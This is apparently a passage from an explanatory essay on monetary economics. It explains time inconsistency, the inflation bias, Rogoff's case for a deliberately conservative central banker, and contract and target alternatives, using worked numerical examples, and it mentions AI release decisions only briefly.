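# Central bank independence: delegating to a deliberately biased expert, and what it implies for AI risk decisions

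## Why a well-meaning government cannot keep a promise of low inflation

Central bank independence means that the elected government cannot give day-to-day instructions to the officials who set a country's monetary policy. A central bank issues the currency and steers short-term interest rates. When it lowers rates, borrowing becomes cheaper, households and firms spend more, output and employment tend to rise for a while, and prices rise too. When it raises rates, spending slows. The law directs the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" (Anna Kovner, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Econ Focus, 2026).

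Central bank independence is fairly recent. As late as 1930, only ten countries had a government-owned central bank, according to Rogoff's 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*. Many countries made their central banks more independent only from the early 1990s. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew heavily on academic theory when they did so, according to *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize.

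In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that a society can do better by handing monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, meaning one who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In principle, the same argument could apply wherever a government struggles to stick to its own plans, perhaps including its plans for the release of powerful AI systems.

Rogoff's conclusion contradicts the ally principle, the usual starting point for political scientists who study delegation, which is to choose the delegate whose aims are closest to your own. A legislature hands a task to an agency because the agency knows more or has more time, and the legislature cannot check every choice. If their aims differ, the agency will make some decisions that the legislature would not have made. By the same logic, a public that cares about jobs and prices in some proportion should look for a central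 banker who cares about them in the same proportion.

The advice fails in monetary policy because even a competent government that fully shares the public's aims ends up with more inflation than anyone wants.

### How surprise inflation raises employment

Employers and workers usually fix wages in money terms well ahead of time. Suppose a union and a firm both expect prices to rise by 2 per cent over the coming year and agree on a 2 per cent raise. If prices then rise by 5 per cent, the firm sells its goods for 5 per cent more while paying its workers only 2 per cent more. Labour is now about 3 per cent cheaper in real terms, so the firm hires more workers. The central bank can therefore raise employment for a time by creating more inflation than people expected.

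This works only because the union guessed wrong. If it had expected 5 per cent inflation, it would have asked for a 5 per cent wage rise, and the firm would have had no reason to hire more workers. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps developed this idea in the late 1960s. They argued that unemployment depends on the gap between actual and expected inflation, and settles at a "natural rate" whenever people expect inflation correctly, whether prices are rising by 2 per cent a year or by 10. In the early 1970s Robert Lucas added the hypothesis of rational expectations, under which people make the best forecast their information allows, including what they know about how the government behaves.

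Wage setters have good reason to try to predict inflation, since they lose real pay until the next contract if they guess wrong. They can also learn a lot before the price figures come out. When voters elect a new government that minds inflation less than the last one, a sensible union revises its forecast the same week.

The argument assumes only that people can partly predict how policymakers will respond to circumstances, not that they forecast perfectly. How well people forecast was in dispute when this literature began, and one study that measured expectations directly had found systematic errors.

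### Houses in the flood plain

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but stops being best once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) made this idea central to the study of policy and illustrated it with a flood plain. Suppose nobody should build houses there, because protecting them would cost more than they are worth to society. Suppose also that once houses are there, building dams and levees is better than letting them flood. The best plan is for the government to announce that it will never build dams or levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to let houses flood.

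If a government says it will not build levees to protect new houses on a flood plain, people do not believe it. They can work out that it will build the levees once a few hundred families live by the river. So the families move in, and the army engineers build the levees. The government acted sensibly at every point and still got the result it wanted to avoid.

Kydland and Prescott's general version has two periods. In the first, people make a decision that depends on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, the government can no longer change that decision, so a government choosing afresh ignores how expectations of its policy affected it. Economists call this discretion. A government under commitment is bound to the policy it announces, and takes that effect into account when choosing it.

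The government in the flood plain wants the same thing throughout, so weak will does not explain the bad result. Kydland and Prescott state outright that short-sightedness is not the reason either, since their policymaker weighs the whole future. Kovner compares the problem to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the sirens sang, and to the screen-time limits that people set on their own phones. These examples show why someone might want to be bound, but they mislead about the cause, because the phone user's wishes change between morning and evening. The bad result also doesn't depend on conflict between groups. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints about government are easy to understand under a greedy despot or among citizens with conflicting goals, and that the surprise of the 1977 paper was that trouble arises even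 among identical households.

Economists had long argued about whether to tie policymakers to rules, but the case for rules faced an objection. A policymaker with a free hand could adopt any desirable policy, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes this as the state of the debate until 1977. The flood plain example answers the objection, because a policymaker with a free hand can announce a policy of never building levees but cannot bind himself to it.

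### From levees to prices

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) turned their example into the model that most later work uses. Wage setters take the place of the house builders. The government wants them to expect stable prices, because then wages rise slowly and inflation can stay low without job losses. But once wages are set, a little surprise inflation would raise employment, so the government has a reason to break its promise of stable prices.

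The model needs two equations. Society's loss, a score in which higher is worse, is

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation and y is output relative to its normal level. The number k says how far above normal society would like output to be, and λ is the weight that society puts on output as against inflation. Because of the squares, a miss twice as large counts four times as much. Output follows

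y = π − πᵉ + ε

where πᵉ is the inflation that wage setters expected and ε is a supply shock, zero on average and with variance σ². A jump in the price of oil is a negative ε, which lowers output at any given rate of inflation.

Wage setters form their expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and sign their contracts. Then the shock arrives, and the government sees it before choosing actual inflation, π. *The Making of Optimal and Consistent Policy* (Yuan, Miller and Chen, 2006) sets out the same sequence. The government has the same aims as society, and everyone knows the model.

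The government moves last, so it treats πᵉ and ε as fixed. It puts the second equation into the first and looks for the π at which a little more inflation would add as much loss as the extra output would remove:

π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0, which gives π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

Wage setters can do this algebra too. They do not yet know the shock, so they put it at its average of zero, and their forecast has to match what the government will then do on average:

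πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which gives πᵉ = λk

Putting that forecast back into the government's choice yields

π = λk − ελ/(1 + λ) and y = ε/(1 + λ)

The term λk is the inflation bias, the extra inflation that occurs every year whether or not there is a shock. Output does not depend on k, so it averages zero, its normal level, however much more society would like. The other term in the formula for inflation is useful because it lets the government respond to shocks. When a bad shock hits, the government lets prices rise somewhat, which reduces the fall in output.

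Suppose λ = 1 and k = 1, so that society weighs output and inflation equally and would like output 1 per cent above normal, and suppose there is no shock. If wage setters believe a promise of zero inflation, a government that keeps the promise has a loss of 1, all of it from output falling short of the target. Choosing inflation of 0.5 per cent instead raises output by 0.5 per cent and cuts the loss to 0.5, so the government breaks its promise. If wage setters foresee this and expect 0.5 per cent, the government will choose 0.75, and if they expect 0.75, it will choose 0.875. The government does what they expect only when they expect 1 per cent, and its loss is then 2.

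At that point the government cannot do better by holding prices stable either. If it chose zero inflation while wage setters expected 1 per cent, output would fall 1 per cent below normal and its loss would be 4. Barro and Gordon therefore compare advising such a government to hold prices stable with advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs. On their reading, the high inflation of the 1970s could have arisen under sensible, honest governments that were unable to commit to low inflation.

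With the shock restored and σ² = 4, a typical shock moves output by about 2 per cent. Expected loss is then 4.0 under discretion and 3.0 under commitment. Commitment means the government binds itself, before anyone signs a wage contract, to the formula π = −ελ/(1 + λ), which keeps the response to shocks and drops the bias. Yuan and colleagues' general expression for the best possible plan gives the same 3.0. The table splits these losses into their parts and adds, for comparison, a law that fixes inflation at zero whatever happens.

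| Source of the loss | Discretion | Commitment | Inflation fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation above zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output short of what society wants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swings in inflation after shocks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swings in output after shocks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected loss | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Discretion and commitment differ only in the top row. The loss from low output is 1 in every column, because no monetary policy can raise output on average once people foresee it.

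Following the ally principle would not solve this problem, because a delegate with exactly the government's λ and k would face the same choice after the same wage contracts and produce the same 4.0. A government that cared more about jobs would do worse, since a larger λ increases the inflation bias without adding jobs on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this result striking and attributes it entirely to the lack of commitment. The ally principle covers what the delegate will decide but omits what other people do beforehand, once they know who will decide.

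### Why the government does not simply bind itself

Writing a rigid zero-inflation rule into law would remove the bias, but output would then absorb every shock in full. The right-hand column of the table shows that, with shocks this large, the rule does worse than discretion. In this model, the rule does worse whenever the shock variance σ² exceeds (1 + λ)k², which is 2 here, and better when the variance is below that threshold.

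A law could in theory specify the right response to every shock, but Rogoff doubts that anyone could write one. He notes that hardly anybody in 1960 would have known how to respond to an oil shock, and legislators cannot plan for events they have never encountered. A vaguer law with an exception for emergencies would tempt governments to claim emergencies, while a very detailed one would be hard for outsiders to check.

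Reputation is the more serious alternative. Barro and Gordon consider a public that expects zero inflation until the government delivers anything else, and expects the full inflation bias from then on. In the numerical example, leaving shocks aside, cheating lowers the government's loss by 0.5 this year and raises it by 1 in every later year. A government that values next year more than a third as much as this year will therefore keep its promise, without a law or an independent official. That condition is not demanding, so the failure is not inevitable in this model.

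Reputation is still fragile. Rogoff argues that the same model allows many outcomes, including one in which the government never earns any trust, and that millions of wage setters have no way within it to coordinate on one of them. The length of the public's distrust also matters. If it lasts only a year, the government must value next year more than half as much as this year to keep its promise. A cabinet that expects to lose an upcoming election may not value next year that much.

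### Where the wish for extra output comes from

The argument requires k to be above zero, because with k = 0 the bias λk vanishes and discretion does as well as commitment. So why would a society want more output than its economy normally produces?

Barro and Gordon argue that the normal level of employment is itself too low. Workers keep only part of what an extra hour's work is worth after income tax, so they work less than they would if they kept all of it. Unemployment benefit makes taking a job less urgent. The natural rate of unemployment is therefore above the efficient rate, and a well-meaning government would like to lower it. The government cannot remove these distortions because it needs the tax revenue, so surprise inflation looks like another way to reduce unemployment.

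Besides raising employment, surprise inflation shrinks the real value of the government's debts and of the money people hold, so it acts as a tax that people can't avoid because they didn't expect it. Barro and Gordon show that the same logic applies to this motive. Investors and savers anticipate it, so the government can't surprise them systematically, but the equilibrium rate of inflation still rises, particularly in wartime or when public debt is large.

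The best-known objection comes from Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former Vice-Chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, in lectures he gave in 1996 and published in 1998 as *Central Banking in Theory and Practice*. He argues that real central bankers try to keep output at its normal level, not above it. If he is right, k is zero for the people who actually choose π, and they do not feel the temptation behind the inflation bias.

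The usual reply is that elected governments press central bankers to inflate. Kovner argues that politicians facing re-election may favour growth now at the expense of what comes later. In Rogoff's account, the pressure arises even without an election. Once wage contracts are in place, Congress "genuinely wishes" that the central banker would inflate more, and it complains that interest rates are too high, although it had good reasons for choosing him and will have good reasons to reappoint him. On this reading, Blinder's colleagues could aim at normal output because the law protected them from people who wanted output above normal (a k above zero). His evidence comes from inside an independent central bank, so it cannot show how a finance ministry would behave with the same powers.

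Promises can still help when k is zero. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points to later models with no general inflation bias, in which a believable commitment to low future inflation reduces the output and jobs lost in bringing down a temporary rise in inflation today.

Still, the reply supports independence better than it supports bias. In the model, an official who weighs output exactly as the public does, aims only at its normal level, and answers to nobody who wants more chooses π = −ελ/(1 + λ). This is the commitment plan, and society's loss is 3.0. A stronger dislike of inflation would have nothing to correct. Rogoff's case for appointing a deliberately biased official therefore depends on the official still being subject to some of the pressure for extra output.

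## How strong the central banker's bias should be

Wage setters sign their contracts before the policymaker acts. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) kept that order but gave the policy decision to a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to employment. He showed that the weight should be large but finite.

The temptation to inflate does not disappear under this banker. Like the public, he would prefer output to be k above normal, and he chooses inflation afresh each year with no promise to hold him. He differs from the public only in how heavily he counts missing output against inflation. His loss is

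L_b = π² + λ_b(y − k)²

with λ_b smaller than the public's λ.

Rogoff's own version adds weight to inflation instead of taking weight away from output. *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1998) uses a simplified form in which the banker's loss is in effect (1 + x)π² + λ(y − k)², where x is the extra weight. Dividing this loss by 1 + x does not change which outcome minimizes it, so this banker behaves exactly like one with λ_b = λ/(1 + x). If the public weighs output and inflation equally (λ = 1) and the banker weighs inflation twice as heavily as the public does (x = 1), then λ_b = 0.5.

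### Lower inflation every year, less help after a shock

The banker solves the same problem as the government did, with λ_b in place of λ, and wage setters can again work out the answer in advance. They expect inflation of λ_b·k, and the outcome is

π = λ_b·k − ελ_b/(1 + λ_b) and y = ε/(1 + λ_b)

The inflation bias falls from λk to λ_b·k. With k = 1, a banker who counts inflation twice as heavily as the public does cuts the bias from 1 per cent a year to 0.5. Unions that know he is in charge ask for smaller raises, which gives him less reason to inflate. Average output does not fall.

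The banker's bias harms society when a shock hits. Suppose an oil price jump would lower output by 2 per cent if inflation did not change (ε = −2). The government would let inflation rise by 1 point above its average, and output would fall 1 per cent below normal. The banker with λ_b = 0.5 lets inflation rise by only 0.67 of a point, so output falls by 1.33 per cent. A banker who cares only about inflation (λ_b = 0) allows no rise, and output falls by 2 per cent. The government's response is also what the commitment plan prescribes, so a banker with any other weight handles shocks worse than the government would. Rogoff named this trade-off in the subtitle of his 1983 working paper, "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs".

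### The best size of the bias

Society judges the banker's results by its own weight, λ. Putting his π and y into society's loss and averaging over the possible shocks gives

Expected loss = (λ_b·k)² + σ²(λ_b/(1 + λ_b))² + λ[σ²/(1 + λ_b)² + k²]

The first term is the loss from average inflation, and the second is the loss from swings in inflation. The bracket contains the loss from swings in output and the loss from average output falling short of what society wants. The choice of banker doesn't affect the loss from this shortfall.

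Now raise λ_b a little, which means appointing someone slightly closer to the public. The cost of average inflation grows at the rate 2λ_b·k². The two costs that come from shocks together shrink at the rate 2σ²(λ − λ_b)/(1 + λ_b)³. The best banker is the one at whom these two rates are equal:

λ_b·k²(1 + λ_b)³ = σ²(λ − λ_b)

As λ_b rises from zero to λ, the public's own weight, the left side increases steadily from zero and the right side decreases steadily to zero. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one value of λ_b, strictly between zero and λ.

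Two comparisons show why, again with λ = k = 1 and σ² = 4. A government that delegates to a banker with λ_b = 0.9 cuts the loss from average inflation from 1 to 0.81. The loss from shocks rises by less than 0.01, because the government's own response was already the best one and a small departure from the best choice adds very little loss. Economists call this general result the envelope theorem, and Rogoff used it in his proof. Compared with a banker who cares only about inflation, one with λ_b = 0.1 accepts average inflation of 0.1 per cent, which adds 0.01 to society's loss, but his modest response to shocks reduces that loss by 0.66.

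| Banker's weight on output, λ_b | Loss from average inflation | Loss from swings after shocks | Loss from low average output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.53 (best) | 0.28 | 2.19 | 1.00 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 3.78 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

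The best banker here counts inflation about 1.9 times as heavily as the public does. If shocks are smaller, his preferences should differ more from the public's. With σ² = 1, the best λ_b is about 0.31, so he counts inflation about 3.2 times as heavily.

| Who sets inflation | Expected loss, σ² = 4 | Expected loss, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The government, choosing afresh each year | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| The best banker | 3.47 | 1.73 |
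| A banker who cares only about inflation | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| The government, if it could commit | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Being able to commit would lower the loss by 1.0 whether shocks are large or small. The best banker achieves a little over half of that gain when shocks are large and about three quarters when they are small. He never gets all of it, because he still inflates a little every year and still helps too little after shocks. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) looks back on the model and counts this modest remaining inflation bias as one of its results. The bias remains because the banker is left some room to respond to shocks.

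A banker who cares only about inflation does worse than the government in the first column and better in the second. The dividing line is the one for a law that fixes inflation at zero, since this banker would do exactly what the law requires, and it follows from the loss formula. With λ_b = 0, expected loss is λσ² + λk². With no delegation it is λ²k² + λσ²/(1 + λ) + λk². Subtracting, the banker wins if λ²σ²/(1 + λ) is less than λ²k², which simplifies to

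σ² < (1 + λ)k²

At the boundary, which is σ² = 2 in the example, total bias and no delegation both give a loss of 3.0. The best banker, with λ_b of about 0.41, gives a loss of 2.34.

### Choosing the banker before the shocks arrive

The condition for the best banker is a fourth-degree equation in λ_b. Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model*, solved it exactly and narrowed the range in which the answer must lie. Written in terms of the extra weight on inflation, it becomes

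x = (k²/σ²)(1 + λ/(1 + x))³

The bracket on the right is between 1 and 1 + λ, so the best x lies between k²/σ² and (1 + λ)³k²/σ². With λ = k = 1 and σ² = 4, these bounds are 0.25 and 2, and the best x is 0.89.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts find that a society needs a more biased banker if its natural rate of unemployment is higher, because the temptation to inflate is then stronger, and a less biased one if shocks vary more. Less obviously, they find that a public that cares more about jobs should add more extra weight on inflation, because it suffers a larger inflation bias under its own government and so has more to gain from a banker whose priorities differ from its own. In the example, doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises the best x from 0.89 to about 1.48.

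They also tested these predictions on nineteen industrial countries from 1960 to 1993 and found little support. Only one of the four influences they considered, how strongly surprise inflation lowers unemployment, was statistically significant. They could not observe how conservative each central bank should have been, so they inferred it from the part of each central bank's legal independence that the four influences did not explain.

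Their more useful addition concerns a government that interferes. They suppose that policy follows a mixture of the banker's aims and the public's, in which the banker's share, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures his independence. Policy then depends only on the product of γ and the extra weight, x. If the government has half the say, x must double from 0.89 to about 1.8 to produce the same policy. A country could in principle make up for weak legal protection of its central bank by appointing a sterner banker than it would need if the protection were strong.

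The government has to choose the banker before it knows how large the shocks will be, so it may choose the wrong one. Suppose it expects calm years, with σ² = 1, and appoints the banker with λ_b = 0.31. If the variance turns out to be 4, society's expected loss is 3.65, compared with 3.47 under the best banker for that variance and 4.0 with the government setting policy itself. The opposite mistake does less harm. In calm years, a banker suited to large shocks gives an expected loss of 1.83, against 1.73 for the best choice. But if the variance rises above about 6.5, so that typical shocks exceed 2.5 per cent of output, the banker chosen for calm years does worse than the government would have done alone.

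Rogoff has continued to write about this danger. In the 1985 paper he argued that it would have been a mistake to write Milton Friedman's rule of fixed money growth into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money unstable. By 2021 Rogoff was complaining of "inflation-targeting evangelism" among central banks, and he argued that they had helped deepen the recession by being slow to depart from their normal rules in 2008.

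Rogoff names John Taylor and Lars Svensson among the economists who think a central bank that follows the right rule can be credible without giving up flexibility. Taylor proposed a simple formula for setting interest rates in 1993, and Svensson favoured setting policy by forecasts. Rogoff answers that the right rule changes. By 2021 he thought the interest rate built into Taylor's formula was too high and the formula's weight on output too low by at least half. A rule fixed in law would have been wrong for years, and a rule that officials may revise brings back the temptation to inflate.

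### Why the banker has to decide and not merely advise

Hiring a stern banker only as an adviser would not give a government the benefit of his sternness, because it could still ignore his advice. Suppose it hires a banker with λ_b = 0.5, and the unions, trusting that his advice will prevail, sign contracts that allow for 0.5 per cent inflation. With no shock, he recommends 0.5 per cent. But the government has the public's weight of 1, and once the contracts are signed, its own best choice is 0.75 per cent. The gap is wider after the oil shock, when he recommends 1.17 per cent and the government prefers 1.75 per cent.

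The unions can foresee this, so they go on expecting 1 per cent, and society's loss stays at 4.0, the same as without an adviser. Wage setters respond to the aims of whoever makes the final decision, so the banker lowers inflation only if they believe that he makes it.

Referees raised this point when Rogoff tried to publish the paper, which had first circulated at the International Monetary Fund in 1982. They commented that a central bank's independence was superficial, because the government could take it away whenever convenient. Rogoff thought that creating an independent central bank could put enough barriers in the government's way to make independence meaningful, but in his model that is an assumption. The 4.0 falls to 3.47 only if overruling the banker is difficult enough that the government leaves him alone.

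Most economic theory about experts treats their bias only as a drawback. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an adviser who knows something the decision maker does not, and whose aims differ from hers, reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A small example shows why. A minister must set a budget whose right size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 million. An official knows the right size but always wants 1 million more. If the minister believed his exact figures, he would add a million to each of them. She knows this, so she can't rely on them. The most informative advice he can credibly give is whether the right size is below or above 3 million. If he says "below", she spends 1.5 million, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", she spends 6.5 million. He has no reason to lie, because when the right size is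 exactly 3 million he wants 4 million, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he prefers the smaller budget when the right size is below 3 million and the larger one when it is above.

With this advice, the minister's loss, measured as the average squared error with spending in millions, is about 3.1. With no advice, she would spend 5 million every time and her loss would be about 8.3. If she let the official decide, he would always overspend by 1 million and her loss would be 1.

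Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that, quite generally, a decision maker does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the example, she should delegate until the official's bias reaches about 2.9 million and decide alone beyond that. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

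Dessein and Rogoff both recommend giving authority to a biased expert, but for opposite reasons. Dessein's minister tolerates the official's bias to benefit from what he knows, and would gladly replace him with an equally well-informed official who shared her aims. Rogoff's government sees the shock as clearly as the banker does, so it has nothing to learn from him, and a banker who shared its aims would be useless to it. The reasons differ because every union acts on a forecast of inflation before the banker decides, whereas nobody outside the ministry acts on a forecast of the minister's budget. The ally principle still holds when nobody acts in advance.

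The two problems can also occur together, and advice then does harm. Suppose the government cannot see the shock and relies on a stern adviser who can. The government keeps its full inflation bias and responds to shocks using only coarse reports. With σ² = 4, its expected loss is between the 4.0 it would have with full information and the 6.0 it would have with none. Expertise is therefore another argument, besides Rogoff's, for giving the banker authority, although a large bias weakens it.

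### When nobody wants extra output

If Blinder is right that central bankers aim only at normal output, a biased appointee has nothing to correct in the one-year model, but can still be useful in models that run over many years.

In these models, firms set prices based partly on what they expect. If their costs jump for a year, the central bank can limit price rises now by promising to keep policy tight for some time after the jump has passed, because firms that expect weak demand later raise prices less today. But once the jump has passed, tight policy only reduces output, so a bank that is free to reconsider will drop the plan. Firms foresee this and raise prices more at the start. Economists call this problem stabilization bias. Inflation is right on average, but shocks do more damage than they would if the bank could commit to its plan.

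Blake and Kirsanova (2011), in *Inflation Conservatism and Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions*, describe earlier work in which a conservative banker reduces this bias too. Clarida, Galí and Gertler showed in 1999 that such a banker, with no power to commit, can do as well as one who committed in advance to the best policy rule. On that evidence, Blinder's point removes one reason for appointing a conservative, but reducing this bias remains another.

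### A finance ministry that reacts

The government, which sets taxes and public spending, can respond to what the central bank does and may want different things. Two pairs of economists included this in their models and reached opposite conclusions about the conservative banker.

Adam and Billi (2010), in *Distortionary Fiscal Policy and Monetary Policy Goals*, study an economy in which firms have some monopoly power and the government pays for public services with a tax on wages. The monopoly power and the tax keep output below its efficient level, so the central bank and the government both want to raise it, but neither can commit to future policies. The central bank inflates too much, as in Rogoff's model. The government spends too much because, when it decides year by year, it overlooks how its spending crowds out private consumption. With typical values for the economy, inflation is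 about 4.5 per cent higher and public spending about 14 per cent higher than if both could commit. Households are as badly off as if they had lost more than 8 per cent of their consumption in every period.

A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does reduces that loss at every degree of bias Adam and Billi consider. How strong the bias should be depends on whether the government or the central bank moves first. If the government sets its budget before the central bank sets interest rates, it knows that extra spending will bring higher rates, which will reduce private consumption. When the banker cares only about inflation, this threat is strong enough that the government chooses the right level of spending, and the entire loss disappears.

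If the government and the central bank decide at the same time, or the central bank goes first, the government takes interest rates as given. Low inflation then makes extra spending look cheaper, so a sterner central bank leads to more overspending. The best banker still cares mostly about inflation, but about half of the loss remains. Appointing a banker who cares about nothing else typically adds a loss worth several per cent of consumption. Adam and Billi therefore reach Rogoff's conclusion that the bias should be strong but not total, without including any shocks in the calculation.

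Blake and Kirsanova find that a conservative central banker nearly always lowers welfare if the government acts strategically, meaning that it considers the central bank's priorities and likely reactions. A slight bias can be harmless, but a larger one does substantial damage, even though the government in their model wants exactly what society wants. When the bank and the government have different aims, each can partly undo what the other does. The result holds regardless of who moves first, how much public debt there is, and whether the government adjusts taxes or spending.

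Much of the disagreement between Adam and Billi and Blake and Kirsanova comes from their studying different questions. Adam and Billi measure average levels of inflation and spending in an economy where output is too low. Blake and Kirsanova assume a subsidy that removes this shortfall, so there is no average inflation for a stern banker to cut, and they measure how well the two authorities handle shocks. They present their work as a complement to an earlier paper by Adam and Billi. A country whose politicians push for output above normal is closer to Adam and Billi's case. If a country's authorities agree on their targets and argue only about how to respond to shocks, it is closer to Blake and Kirsanova's case, and the argument for a biased banker is weak.

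### Interest rates near zero

Rogoff's model assumes the central bank can always raise or lower inflation. After 2008, many central banks had cut interest rates to about zero and could hardly cut them further, yet inflation stayed below their targets. A central banker who strongly dislikes inflation seems poorly suited to those conditions.

*Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* comes to the opposite conclusion. It studies an economy in which interest rates sometimes hit zero and the central bank cannot commit to future policy. Firms know that in a future slump the bank may be unable to cut rates enough to stop prices falling, so they keep their prices lower today. Inflation therefore runs below target even when rates are well above zero. To bring it back up, the bank would have to push output above normal, and a banker who shares society's concern for steady output will go only part of the way.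 The paper shows that appointing Rogoff's conservative banker brings inflation closer to target and raises welfare, both when rates are at zero and when they are not.

The word "conservative" can describe two kinds of central banker. The banker in this model dislikes inflation below the target as much as inflation above it, so he works harder than other bankers would to raise inflation when it is too low. The other kind simply hates rising prices. In Rogoff's model the two would behave the same way, because the target is zero and the pressure on inflation is always upward. When interest rates are near zero, the second kind would do harm, so a government choosing an appointee would have to tell them apart.

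Another response to rates near zero is average inflation targeting, in which the central bank promises to make up for years of low inflation by allowing higher inflation later. The Federal Reserve adopted a version in 2020. At a Federal Reserve conference in May 2025, Rogoff (2025) argued in *Discussion of "Lessons for the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy"* that such policies fail because they neglect political pressure. He still thought the most robust design was "conservative" central bankers with a strong commitment to stable inflation.

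## Contracts, inflation targets and overrides as alternatives to a biased appointee

Rogoff's banker lowers average inflation but does too little when a shock hits. In the running example (λ = k = 1 and σ² = 4), the best such banker cuts society's loss from 4.0 to 3.47, while a government that could commit would reach 3.0. In the 1990s economists proposed ways to close this gap. Carl Walsh would fine the banker for inflation, Lars Svensson would give him a lower inflation target, and Susanne Lohmann would let the government overrule him, subject to a penalty.

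### A fine for inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treats the banker as an employee whose pay depends on results. The banker weighs inflation and output exactly as the public does, but he also loses c for every point of inflation. His loss is

L + cπ = π² + λ(y − k)² + cπ

To see how large the fine should be, suppose there is no shock and wage setters expect zero inflation. A little surprise inflation would bring output closer to what society wants, and would reduce society's loss at the rate of 2λk per point. A fine of c = 2λk cancels this gain, so the banker leaves inflation at zero. When there is a shock, he chooses the π that satisfies

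π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + λk = 0

The two terms in λk cancel, which leaves π = λ(πᵉ − ε)/(1 + λ). Wage setters put the shock at its average of zero, so their forecast has to satisfy πᵉ = λπᵉ/(1 + λ), and only πᵉ = 0 does. The outcome is

π = −ελ/(1 + λ) and y = ε/(1 + λ)

This is the commitment plan, and its loss in the running example is 3.0. The inflation bias is gone, and the banker still lets prices rise after a bad shock as much as the public would want. The fine adds the same amount to the cost of an extra point of inflation every year, so it lowers inflation equally in all years without changing how the banker reacts to shocks.

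The government can run this scheme by observing only inflation, without seeing the shock, and Walsh shows that the result holds even when the banker has private information. The contract also does not require a law prescribing the right response to every shock, which Rogoff had doubted anyone could write.

The fine has to match the temptation it offsets, which comes from the banker's concern for output. If the banker cares only about inflation, a fine of 2 per point raises society's loss from 5.0 to 6.0. He has no temptation to offset, so he produces inflation of −1 per cent every year, because the fine becomes a bonus when inflation is below zero. Walsh (1995) stresses in a companion paper, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, that a contract based on inflation alone gives the best result only if the banker shares society's weights. A banker with other weights needs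 a more complicated contract.

### A target set below what society wants

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reaches the same result without a fine. His banker also has the public's weights, but aims for inflation λk below the rate that is best for society. That rate is zero in the model, so the target is −λk, and the banker's loss is

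(π + λk)² + λ(y − k)² = π² + λ(y − k)² + 2λkπ + λ²k²

The first three terms on the right are the loss of a banker under Walsh's fine. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect his choices, and the two bankers behave identically.

Few governments would announce a target of falling prices, but the arithmetic works whatever inflation rate is best for society. If that rate were 2 per cent, the target in the running example would be 1 per cent, and the wish for extra output would push average inflation up to 2 per cent. The bank would overshoot its official target in a typical year, and wage setters would know this when they signed their contracts. Svensson accepts that such targets may be exceeded on average and may have imperfect credibility, but he thinks they can still reduce inflation and look much easier to put into practice than a pay contract.

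### Biased weights and biased targets

Svensson distinguishes Rogoff's "weight-conservative" banker from an "inflation-target-conservative" one. The weight-conservative banker accepts less extra inflation to save a given amount of output. The inflation-target-conservative banker makes the same trade as the public but starts from lower inflation. The table compares the two after an oil shock that would lower output by 2 per cent if inflation did not change.

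| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Rise in inflation after the shock | Output after the shock | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.0 |
| Rogoff's best banker (λ_b = 0.53) | 0.53 | 0.69 | −1.31 | 3.47 |
| A banker with the public's weights and a fine or a low target | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.0 |

The economist Robert Hall, commenting on Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), compared the problem to criminal sentencing. A judge is tempted to be lenient because the crime has already happened and the sentence can't deter it. One remedy is to appoint tough judges, but Hall worried that they might also convict the innocent, just as tough central bankers do not care about recessions. He preferred a central banker with ordinary preferences who is penalized for inflation.

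The fine and the target are no longer interchangeable when nobody knows exactly what the banker wants. Suppose everyone knows how much he cares about output, but he is equally likely to weigh inflation one and a half times as heavily as the public does or half as heavily. Walsh's fine still brings inflation to zero in a year without shocks, because it cancels the temptation to inflate regardless of how much he dislikes inflation. The effect of a low target, however, depends on how much he minds missing it. The target that makes inflation average zero is now −1.14 per cent, and inflation is about −0.29 per cent if he is stern and +0.29 per cent if he is lenient.

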